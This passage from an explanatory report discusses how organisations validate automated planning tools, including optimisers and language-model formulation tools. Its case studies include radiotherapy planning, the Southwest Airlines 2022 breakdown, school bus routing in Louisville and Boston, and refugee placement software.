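The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) gives more detailed advice on the review itself. Its Task Group 275 report makes recommendations for physics plan review based on a formal risk assessment. Court and colleagues note that the report identified wrong prescriptions and margins as high-risk failures and suggested automated tools for checking margins. However, *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy* points out that the task group wrote before the recent spread of automation. It also cites several studies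 in which checklists improved error detection. AAPM later assigned another group to turn the task group's recommendations into minimum practice standards.

Physicists may check several plans before they meet a serious error, so ordinary work gives them little practice at finding one. AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review* offers mock plans with embedded errors, and AAPM (2024) devoted a report to the method. In *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions*, Gay, Gronberg and colleagues developed ways to add errors of a chosen size and location to dose distributions, so that trainees can practise on realistic examples. A department could use the same material to measure how often its reviewers catch errors, but it should keep some plans out of training so that reviewers haven't already seen the answers.

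### What a hospital must validate itself

A supplier can test its product only on the cases it has. Neither that testing nor FDA clearance covers a hospital's current data, local rules or reviewers.

| What may differ locally | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|
| Treatment protocol | Compare every default dose, limit and margin with the written protocol |
| Patients | Run the tool on past cases, including unusual anatomy, and ask staff what they would change |
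| Links between systems | Send a known case through and compare the scan, outlines and doses at each end |
| Staff skills and beds | Remove the last qualified nurse or free bed and confirm that the model finds no plan |
| Durations | Compare predicted and actual times for each procedure and surgical team |
| Scarce supplies | Count recipients by job, ward and age at the amount actually available |
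| Reviewers | Plant errors and count both the catches and the false alarms |
| Release of plans | Try to send an unapproved plan to a test patient's record |

Past cases are particularly important when a tool was trained on another hospital's patients, like the 99 in Toronto. Before comparing outlines from two systems, a hospital should decide how large a difference matters. Court and colleagues consider agreement within 1 mm a reasonable expectation, based on limited evidence. Without a limit, reviewers may treat a harmless difference as an error.

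Because physicians may choose differently for real patients, the hospital should also have staff prepare their own plan alongside the computed one when live use begins. The treating physician can choose between the two without knowing which is which, and record the reason. This takes extra planning time, so the hospital may limit it to the first few dozen patients. To catch a rare fault such as a plan based on the wrong scan, the hospital also needs an automatic comparison of the patient's identity and scan date for every plan. It should test this check with a deliberately mismatched scan to confirm that the software blocks the plan.

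## Validation in logistics

A transport plan can be out of date within an hour because roads close, vehicles break down and staff end up in the wrong place, whereas a radiotherapy plan usually stays valid for days. Logistics planners therefore have to keep checking the model's data long after they have checked its rules. In December 2022 Southwest Airlines, one of the largest US carriers, could no longer do this and had to cancel most of its flights for three days. Its software was a conventional optimiser, not a language model, so the case is evidence about running an optimiser under pressure but not about automated formulation.

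### What Southwest's crew software could do

Southwest used one program to reroute aircraft and another, a General Electric product that staff called SkySolver, to repair crew schedules. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told investors that SkySolver repaired the schedules of individual crew members and found crews for uncovered flights by reassigning people or calling on reserves (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

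Both tasks needed up-to-date crew records. The software could repair a crew member's schedule only until their next assignment began. Suppose a pilot was due to fly from Denver to Phoenix in the morning and on to Dallas at one o'clock, and Southwest cancelled the morning flight. Until one o'clock, the software could correct the pilot's schedule and look for someone else to fly to Dallas. After that, a scheduler had to correct the record by hand before the software could assign the pilot to another flight.

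### How the backlog grew

Watterson (2023) described the events to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. A storm that began on 21 December made Southwest cancel almost every flight at Denver and then at Chicago Midway, its two largest stations and the bases of a quarter of its flight crews. Crews generally worked three-day assignments, so one cancelled departure could leave several later flights without a crew. As the storm moved east, Southwest cancelled waves of flights within two hours of departure, according to the US Senate hearing record, instead of in batches well ahead as it normally would. Schedulers fell behind, and by 24 December the disruption was due to crew problems rather than the weather.

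Staff then did by hand the work that the software could no longer do. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, testified that schedulers matched crews to aircraft with pencil and paper while crews waited on hold for hours. KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* reports that dispatchers sent a message to one cockpit asking who was operating the flight. The airline flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition them, and between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers.

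On 26 December, Southwest decided to cut its flights by about two-thirds for the next three days. The reduced schedule had about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000, according to the airline's final review (Southwest Airlines, 2023). This gave staff time to move crews and aircraft into position, and the normal schedule resumed on 30 December. In all, the airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023).

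The U.S. Department of Transportation penalised Southwest $140 million for slow refunds, missing flight notifications and inadequate customer service. The department made no finding about the optimiser, and it closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding. ch-aviation reports that Southwest accepted the settlement but not the department's findings. The department credited Southwest for most of the penalty in return for compensating passengers, and $35 million was due to the US Treasury. Southwest had paid $24 million of that when the department's *Consent Order* (2025) replaced the last $11 million with a credit for investing in the airline's operations centre.

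### Which failures belonged to the optimiser

| Failure | What went wrong | What Southwest changed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | It could not work through a backlog of assignments that had already begun | Installed an upgrade from the supplier |
| Data | Crew records fell behind events | Improved electronic messages between crews and schedulers |
| Staffing | Schedulers could not make all the repairs by hand | Trained extra staff to help in extreme weather |
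| Communication | The operations centre, airports and crew schedulers did not coordinate their decisions | Set common criteria for escalating a problem |
| Winter equipment | Key airports could not de-ice aircraft fast enough | Bought de-icing trucks and secured more de-icing pads |

Southwest's chief executive said the technology was overwhelmed but did not cause the collapse, while the union blamed years of underinvestment. Both had an interest in their version, but they agreed that cancellations outpaced the schedulers and that the software couldn't match crews to aircraft. The storm and the shortage of winter equipment seem to have started the collapse, and the gap in the software slowed recovery. Nobody has published an estimate of how many cancellations each failure caused. A pilot shortage is unlikely to have been the main cause, given how many pilots were travelling as passengers.

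Murray also testified that the aircraft program took little account of crews, so its recovery plan could conflict with the crew program's. Each plan might be optimal for its own model, yet an aircraft could be ready in a city with no crew to fly it. Southwest Airlines (2023) announced the following March that it would better integrate its decisions about aircraft and crews.

Other customers' success with a program may offer a buyer little reassurance. Murray said that other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble. But Watterson told investors that no other airline had asked for the missing function, so perhaps none had faced such a large backlog. GE Aerospace's *Network Operations Crew Optimization*, an undated product sheet, describes the software as suitable for small- and large-scale disruptions but gives no figure that a buyer could compare with its own worst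 disruption.

Southwest could have tested this itself. It had upgraded the crew system earlier in 2022, and according to Murray, a similar breakdown in October 2021 led to more than 2,200 cancellations. Replaying the October weekend with several times as many late cancellations, and with crew records arriving hours late, might well have exposed the gap.

Southwest's later performance is the closest this section has to an independent result from a system in daily use. In the first nine months of 2025, the airline ranked third among the ten largest US carriers for both punctuality and the share of flights completed, up from sixth and eighth respectively in 2022. The U.S. Department of Transportation credits the airline's investments, particularly the $112.4 million spent on its operations centre, which included new tools for recovering aircraft and crew schedules. However, Southwest spent more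 than $1 billion on its operations overall, so the rankings do not show how much the optimisers contributed. The 2022 figures also include the collapse, which makes the later improvement look larger.

### Why drivers leave the computed route

Delivery drivers also depart from computed plans when nothing has gone wrong. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge to study how experienced drivers order their stops. Teams trained their methods on about 6,000 past routes, then predicted the order of stops on new ones. The organisers scored each prediction on how closely it matched the order the driver had followed, so the shortest route did not necessarily get the best score.

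Drivers know where they can park, which roads are hard to use at certain hours and which stops are easiest to serve together. Suppose two customers live on opposite sides of a busy street. The model's route visits one early and the other late because this saves two minutes of driving. The driver serves both from one parking space, which saves six minutes of looking for a second space. If the model counts only driving time, the driver's route appears two minutes slower, although it is four minutes faster overall.

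The winning team, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, added rules learned from past routes to a conventional route optimiser, including some about the order in which drivers visit neighbourhoods. A carrier can similarly check its own records for repeated departures from planned routes. If many drivers avoid the same street before nine, the model probably lacks a fact about that street, but a single driver who reorders every route is more likely acting out of habit.

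The planner can then ask the drivers for the reason, add the suspected rule to the model and re-solve the routes for some other days. If the new routes resemble the ones drivers took on those days and take no longer in practice, the rule is probably real. The time check matters because the challenge rewarded routes that resembled the drivers' own, and a model can also learn drivers' bad habits. If a shortcut breaks a safety rule, the carrier should correct the drivers rather than change the model.

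### A language model for airline revenue

Liang and colleagues tested their automated formulation tool, LEAN-LLM-OPT, on problems from Singapore Airlines. In 15 cases, the tool had to formulate a model for setting how many seats to offer at each fare. In another 21, the model also had to cover which flights to schedule. The researchers report that the tool was among the most accurate methods on the first set. On the second, its plans came close to the best possible value and beat those of competing methods in almost every case.

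The data were simulated, and two of the researchers belong to a joint laboratory of the airline and the National University of Singapore. The tool's reference library included worked examples of this type of model, added for the airline test, so the results don't show how the tool would handle an unfamiliar problem.

Both versions of the tool solved more than 76% of the 101 problems in the researchers' broader benchmark, where the data is in separate files. They did much better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used alone, whose accuracy fell below 50% once the input exceeded 800 tokens. But a planner would still have to find the errors in almost a quarter of the formulations.

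The paper's own worked example contains an error of this kind. A company schedules ten trucks over four periods. A truck must run for at least two hours once started, and must rest for at least one hour before it restarts. The tool writes the resting rule as

y(t−1) − y(t) ≤ 1 − y(t+1)

where y is 1 when the truck is running and 0 when it is not. If a truck runs in period 2 and rests in period 3, the left side equals 1, so the truck must also rest in period 4. The rule therefore forces two periods of rest. Elsewhere the formulation treats two hours as two periods, so a single period should have been enough.

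The mistake doesn't affect this plan, because another constraint already prevents a truck from restarting in period 4, when it could not run for two hours before the schedule ended. But if the company adds a fifth period, the model will reject a truck that runs for two periods, rests for one and runs for two more, which the company's rules allow. A planner could find the error by forcing that pattern on one lightly loaded truck and checking whether the model accepts it. The planner would also have to confirm that a period lasts one hour, because the description doesn't specify this.

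### Revising a model that is already in use

Most organisations that use optimisation already have a working model and need to change it when circumstances change. *Democratizing Large-Scale Re-Optimization with LLM-Guided Model Patches* (Ye, Deza and colleagues, 2026) describes ReOpt-LLM, a tool for making these changes. It is designed for models that an expert has already written and validated. A user describes a change in ordinary words, and a language model turns it into a **model patch**, an explicit list of edits to the data, variables, constraints or objective. The tool then chooses methods to speed up the solver, such as starting from an earlier plan, and returns a new plan.

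Ye and colleagues tested ReOpt-LLM on two large problems. For the supply chain of OCP Group, a Moroccan fertiliser producer, the tool had to respond quickly and keep the new plan close to the one already in progress. For exam timetables at Cornell University, it had more time, and the quality of the timetable mattered more. The researchers report that the solver methods made re-optimisation much more efficient and that the patches made changes easier to interpret and trace. Faster re-optimisation doesn't show that a patch matches what the user intended.

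The user still has to judge the patch, and the clinic model shows why this can be difficult. Suppose the road from South to C floods, and the supply manager tells the tool to stop using it. Setting that shipment to zero leaves no feasible plan, because C must get at least 10 units from each depot. A tool trying to restore feasibility might therefore propose two edits:

```
add      sC = 0
remove   sC ≥ 10
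```

The new plan costs 530. It sends C all 30 units from North and meets every remaining rule. The manager asked for the first edit, but the second removes a safety rule. Someone with authority over C's supply has to decide whether the clinic may depend on one depot for now. Both edits need an expiry date so that they don't outlast the flood.

Ye and colleagues want people without training in optimisation to make such changes, but they also say that small edits can have effects elsewhere in a large model that even experts struggle to trace. Someone who can read a patch may therefore still miss its consequences. A patch that removes or relaxes a constraint needs a specialist's approval, like any other high-stakes change to a model's rules. The developers of both tools ran the tests themselves, and there seem to be no independent results yet from the use of either tool in daily logistics work.

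### Checks before a plan leaves the depot

Whatever software produced the plan, the planner should check it against current facts shortly before release.

| Check | Stop the plan if |
|---|---|
| Hours and safety rules | A driver would exceed a legal limit or miss a break, counting hours already worked |
| Stock | The goods are not in store, or someone has reserved them |
| Vehicle limits | A load is too heavy or too large, or needs refrigeration that the vehicle lacks |
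| Live data | A location, road report or stock count is older than the agreed limit |
| Other plans | The vehicle and its driver would be in different places |
| Changes to the model | A constraint has disappeared or become looser without approval |

Software can make most of these comparisons, but it needs the right details. EU rules, for example, require drivers of heavy goods vehicles to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. A lorry that leaves at 8:00 and drives for five hours would reach its last customer at 13:00 without a break and 13:45 with one. If the customer stops receiving goods at 13:30, a model that omits the break will produce a plan that the driver can't legally complete.

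Live data can be recent and still wrong, so checking them takes some human effort. The planner can call a few drivers and compare their answers with what the screen shows. If the system has the wrong location for six of 60 vans, calls to ten randomly chosen drivers will reveal at least one error about two times in three.

### When to switch to a manual plan

An organisation should decide in advance when it will stop relying on the optimiser. Suppose disruptions break a assignments an hour, staff and software together repair r an hour, and B broken assignments are waiting. If r is greater than a, the time needed to clear the backlog is

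B / (r − a)

The organisation should switch if clearing the backlog would take longer than the time left before the affected departures, or if assignments are breaking at least as fast as planners can repair them, because the backlog will then never clear. With 120 broken assignments, 50 repairs an hour and 20 new breaks an hour, clearing the backlog takes four hours, so the organisation should switch if the next departures are three hours away. The calculation is rough, since each assignment has its own deadline and the rates will change. Planners should also switch if they no longer trust the records of where people and vehicles are, whatever the size of the backlog.

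The manual plan has to cover fewer deliveries than the normal one. Southwest's schedulers could not repair a full holiday schedule by hand, and the airline recovered only after it cut the number of flights. A carrier should therefore measure how many routes its staff can plan by hand in an hour and list in advance which deliveries to keep, for example putting the clinics' insulin before their bandages.

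Cancelling too many flights also does harm. Murray testified that nearly all the flights Southwest cancelled had an assigned captain and first officer, and that the cuts separated more crews from their aircraft. Southwest replied that the reduced schedule ran smoothly and allowed a full recovery. It decided to cut the schedule two days after the weather problem had become a crew problem, and has since set thresholds that alert staff earlier. A threshold helps only if the person on duty when it is reached, including at night and on holidays, has the authority to cut the schedule.

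## Validation in public services

A school district has to get every child home the same day, whereas a carrier that falls behind can postpone its least urgent deliveries. Families also can't easily switch to another provider, so a public body's plan has to be acceptable to them as well as workable. Jefferson County in Kentucky launched a bus plan that didn't work, while Boston approved school start times that met the stated aims but were rejected by families. Both districts used conventional optimisation, not language models.

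### Why Jefferson County changed its buses

Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, introduced new school-choice rules, start times and bus routes on 9 August 2023. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an external review the district later commissioned, describes how these changes depended on one another. Staff knew that the new choices would require 100 to 125 extra routes. The district had ended the previous school year with 731 routes, and staff expected to start the new one with about 550 drivers. They apparently did not give the school board either estimate.

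The district hired AlphaRoute to close this gap. Staggered start times allow one bus to serve several schools, so the company optimised the times and routes together. Drivers had usually made two runs each morning and two each afternoon. Under the new plan, more than half of the buses had at least four runs each afternoon. Louisville Public Media (2023) reports that the network was meant to carry more than 60,000 children with just over 600 drivers.

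### What the model assumed

AlphaRoute gave the district a form for stating its objective and constraints. The district's stated objective was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", with later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. In its note on the form, AlphaRoute turned this into reducing the number of buses and moving most middle and high school start times to after 8:00, and left out crowding and ride length.

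The company also changed several of the timings.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |

Suppose a bus makes 12 stops and picks up 48 pupils. With the district's figures, stopping and loading take 12 × 60 + 48 × 10 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. With AlphaRoute's, they take 10 minutes. If the district was right, a bus scheduled with AlphaRoute's figures loses 10 minutes on every run and reaches its third school 30 minutes late, on a schedule with a five-minute margin. The question marks suggest that the district was guessing, though a morning of timing stops with a stopwatch could have shown which figures were right. Prismatic Services doesn't give measured times or confirm which figures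 the final routes used.

Another entry allowed buses to arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Some district staff thought they had told AlphaRoute that this was only for exceptional cases, but the model allowed it for any bus. A solver will use any permitted delay that reduces the number of buses needed. Reading the rule back to a school principal as "any bus may come 40 minutes after the last lesson" would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

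The model also planned for every pupil eligible for a bus, about 62,700, although many don't ride. Drivers counted about 51,100 riders that December. Poor service may have put some families off by then, but a count before planning could have shown where the district was sending half-empty buses.

### Warnings before the first day

District leaders kept the transportation department out of most of the planning. Its director asked to join when he learned of the work, and they refused. In January 2023 AlphaRoute sent a list of start times and charts of a plan with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and longer rides. The company didn't say how many pupils would be affected or how much longer they would walk or ride. The board approved the start times in March, before anyone had finished the routes.

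Prismatic Services dates the final routes to 17 July, about three weeks before school opened. In a survey that December, 77% of principals recalled having many concerns when they first saw their routes. Hindsight may have raised that figure, but several days before opening, leaders already had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. One principal's team, whose buses were due more than an hour after dismissal, was essentially told to wait and see what happened on the first day.

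A list like this is useful only if someone has decided what to do about it. The district could have set a limit in advance, such as postponing the launch if more than ten schools expected buses over 15 minutes late. Instead, it opened on schedule with the usual number of people on its transport phone line.

### The first day and what followed

Bus tracking data show the delays growing through the morning.

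| School start time | Buses arriving after the bell |
|---|---|
| 7:40 | 45% |
| 8:40 | 74% |
| 9:40 | 82% |

Runs that took longer than planned would produce this pattern, because a late bus starts its next run late. The tracking system may also have wrongly recorded some buses as late. Louisville Public Media (2023) quotes the superintendent, Marty Pollio, blaming "extremely antiquated" technology. Drivers also had no satellite navigation and followed printed directions, while calls overloaded their radios. The new route sheets ran to more than 30 pages instead of about 12, and some left out directions to the first stop.

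The last child got off the bus at 9:58 p.m. (WDRB). The district cancelled six days of classes, according to *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023). Younger pupils returned first, on 18 August, and the last of them got off at 7:43 p.m. The district said this was similar to the first day of the previous year (Louisville Public Media, 2023), so a normal first day was already long. A week later, after temporary fixes, the last drop-off was at 6:52 p.m. (WDRB).

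The underlying problems persisted into December, when 95% of principals said that some buses were still not in place at dismissal, compared with 77% the year before. Buses drove 45% more miles than in the previous December, although AlphaRoute had intended the new routes to reduce mileage. The district later went against Prismatic Services' advice and decided to stop transporting pupils to magnet schools, which offer specialist programmes. It accepted nearly all of the review's recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

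### The supplier's account

AlphaRoute disputes much of this. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the company delivered a final plan in May and that the district then asked for another, using data it didn't send until mid-June. An email of 13 June with the subject "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario" supports his account of the second request. The lead auditor replies in *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (Louisville Public Media, 2024) that the May files were incomplete and meant only for reviewing stop locations.

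The other dispute is over about 5,000 stops that district staff added in July and August. AlphaRoute and, at first, Pollio blamed the failure on these stops, because staff hadn't updated the travel times or the later runs of the same bus. Prismatic Services argues that staff had to add many of them to repair an incomplete plan. By its estimates, 3,000 were for pupils who had kept places at their old schools, 1,250 were for pupils with a stop in only one direction, and 200 were for two schools that the plan had mostly left out. Hanlon called the claim about the two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

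The estimate of 3,000 is probably too high, because it gives each of 1,500 pupils a separate stop in each direction, and neighbours often share one. Neither the company nor the district could say why staff had added each stop. But the additions don't easily explain the whole failure. The 2,500 extra morning stops average four or five for each of the plan's 567 buses. If each stop took a minute, they would add about five minutes a morning, plus detours, which might be long on some routes. It seems most likely that many of the stops were necessary and that nobody recalculated the timetable after adding them.

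Hanlon also says that Prismatic Services is a competitor with a conflict of interest. Prismatic does advise districts on routes and start times, but it says it sells no routing software and disclosed its advisory work in its bid. The auditor's estimates of missing stops depend more on its judgement than the tracking data and the entries on AlphaRoute's form do.

### Checks that would have exposed each fault

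| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Stops and loading took longer than planned | Time a sample of full buses |
| Late collection became routine | Read the 40-minute rule back to principals and count the buses that use it |
| Pupils had no stop | Match every eligible pupil to a morning and an afternoon stop |
| Buses were due after the bell | Compare every scheduled arrival with the school's hours |
| Added stops made later runs late | Recalculate the bus's whole day after each edit |
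| Drivers couldn't follow the directions | Have drivers new to an area drive the routes |

Most of these checks need no knowledge of optimisation. Staff could match pupils to stops in a spreadsheet, and the result would also have settled the argument about the two schools. Like any check of a plan, this one should start from the original records, which in this case are the schools' pupil lists.

The district could also have called earlier customers. Schreiner (2023) reports that AlphaRoute had similar problems in two Ohio cities the year before. Prismatic Services found no sign that the district had contacted references before giving AlphaRoute the work without competitive bidding.

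### Boston's start times

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won Boston's competition for better school bus routes and start times, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* that a district can reuse its buses if it spreads out start times, but must balance the savings against other aims. In Boston, these included later starts for teenagers, whose learning suffers when school begins very early, and a fair distribution of times across the city. Officials planned to spend the savings on classrooms.

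The model largely achieved these aims on paper. The share of older pupils starting at 8:00 or later would have risen from 27% to over 94%, and 84% of the city's 125 schools would have had new start times (*5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017)). In December 2017, the School Committee approved the change, the first in 30 years (Route Fifty, *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019)).

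Families protested, and the district never introduced the new times. Some elementary schools would have had their start times moved by up to two hours, and children as young as four would have started at 7:15. In a statement published by the Boston Teachers Union, parents and students objected to the lack of transparency and said the changes would be a severe hardship for some families.

The district's equity analysis compared racial groups and found similar effects on each. QUEST, a parents' group, pointed out that every group lost popular start times between 8:00 and 9:00, and that more schools serving each group would start before 8:00. It asked whether spreading hardship equally makes a good plan. The same schedule change can also be harder on poorer families. QUEST reported that after-school care for two children from 3:25 to 6:00 cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of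 a family of four on $2,100 a month. An earlier dismissal would add hours of care and increase that bill.

The protesters weren't necessarily a majority. Teenagers who would have slept longer had less reason to organise than parents who had to rearrange their work, and keeping the old times also harmed some children. Officials often have to decide without everyone's consent, but they couldn't tell from the committee's approval whether families could live with the result. A survey about preferred hours can't show this either, because a parent may favour later high school starts and still be unable to manage a 7:15 start for a four-year-old.

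The modellers could have helped with this. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, the tool could find efficient compromises between several criteria drawn from community feedback. Disruption can be one of them. If t is a school's new start time and t₀ its old one, the constraint

|t − t₀| ≤ 60 minutes

rules out a two-hour move. Solving the model with limits of 30, 60 and 120 minutes would show how many buses, and how many late starts for teenagers, each limit costs. Families could then have discussed several plans instead of fighting one. K-12 Dive reports that leaders concluded they needed more community engagement.

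### Refugee placement with room for judgement

Some public services use tools that let staff change the recommendations. HIAS, a US refugee resettlement agency, began using placement software called Annie MOORE in 2018. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) describes the software, which predicts how likely refugees are to find work soon after arrival in each available community. The software then recommends placements that maximise total expected employment, subject to each community's capacity and the services that families need. Staff can move a family, see how the predicted result changes, and rerun the optimisation with some placements fixed.

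Moving one family can affect another. In this example, two towns have room for one family each, and the table gives each family's chance of finding work in each town.

| | Town X | Town Y |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Family 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best plan sends Family 1 to Y and Family 2 to X, for a total of 1.0. Suppose a caseworker knows that a child in Family 1 needs a clinic that only X has. Placing Family 1 in X forces Family 2 into Y, and the total falls to 0.8. The override may well be right, but it leaves Family 2 worse off, and the caseworker should see that before confirming the move.

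Ahani and colleagues projected from data on past arrivals that the software could raise short-term employment by 22% to 38%. The real gain may be smaller, because an optimiser tends to pick placements where the predicted chance of employment is too high. Early employment is also a poor guide to a family's health, schooling or wish to stay. Caseworkers can consider these things, but only if they have time to learn about each family and managers don't judge them on the employment score alone.

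### What a public body owes the people affected

Publishing the objective and constraints lets outsiders find mistakes. In Louisville, a public notice could have stated that the plan minimised the number of buses, allowed 30 seconds for each stop and let buses collect children 40 minutes after dismissal, so drivers and parents would have known what to question. The notice should name who chose the weights, because those are value choices. It should leave out pupils' addresses and other personal data. The contract should allow the district to publish its own rules, since a supplier's trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold them.

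The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The records explain what a tool does, how people oversee it and how to appeal. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal bodies to publish an impact assessment before a system goes into use. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI in advance, seek feedback from the public and offer appeals where appropriate. None of these standards binds a Kentucky school district, and those written for AI may not cover a conventional optimiser, but a local body can still adopt the same practices.

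Tests of how a model affects different groups should include small groups that an average would hide. Prismatic Services reports that special education pupils at five Jefferson County schools had no bus stops and that the plan ignored equipment some pupils were legally entitled to. If 200 of 60,000 pupils have no usable bus, the overall figure still shows that 99.7% have one. The test should count failures separately for pupils with disabilities, low-income families and each neighbourhood, and report results for the worst-affected families as well as the average.

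The body should also decide in advance who judges the results. When Jefferson County considered cutting magnet school transport, senior district staff judged that the plan passed the district's racial equity protocol. Members of a community committee told Louisville Public Media that the plan had failed their review. If the published criteria had stated what counted as a failure, the two groups would have had less room to disagree.

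Consultation works best when officials can still change the plan and people can see what it means for them, such as a child's stop, pickup time and journey length. Staff who will carry out the plan should see it first, so they can correct obvious mistakes before it reaches families. Officials should then publish what they changed in response and what they refused to change, so people can tell whether the consultation had any effect.

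A pilot can test things that models and meetings cannot. In March 2022, Jefferson County planned to start with a small number of schools that August, but it then dropped the pilot and decided to make the whole change in 2023. A useful pilot would have followed the same buses through all their runs, since testing only the schools that start at 7:40 would have missed much of the delay. It would also have needed some drivers who were new to their areas, because experienced drivers can make up for bad directions.

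Some mistakes will still reach the public, so people need both a quick way to have them corrected and a formal appeal. A report of a missing bus stop needs an answer the same day, while a dispute about a school place can wait for someone independent to examine it. If 5% of 60,000 families call and each call takes five minutes, staff need 250 hours to answer them. Where a decision concerns a named person, data protection law may give that person a right to human intervention.

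The person who hears an appeal needs the power to change the plan. In autumn 2023, some Jefferson County families learned that staff couldn't add a stop for their child, and some of them moved their child to another school as a result. Staff should be able to add the stop, recalculate the route and tell the other families on it about their new times, or arrange a smaller vehicle if the bus can't take another stop. They should also record each successful appeal in the log of overrides.
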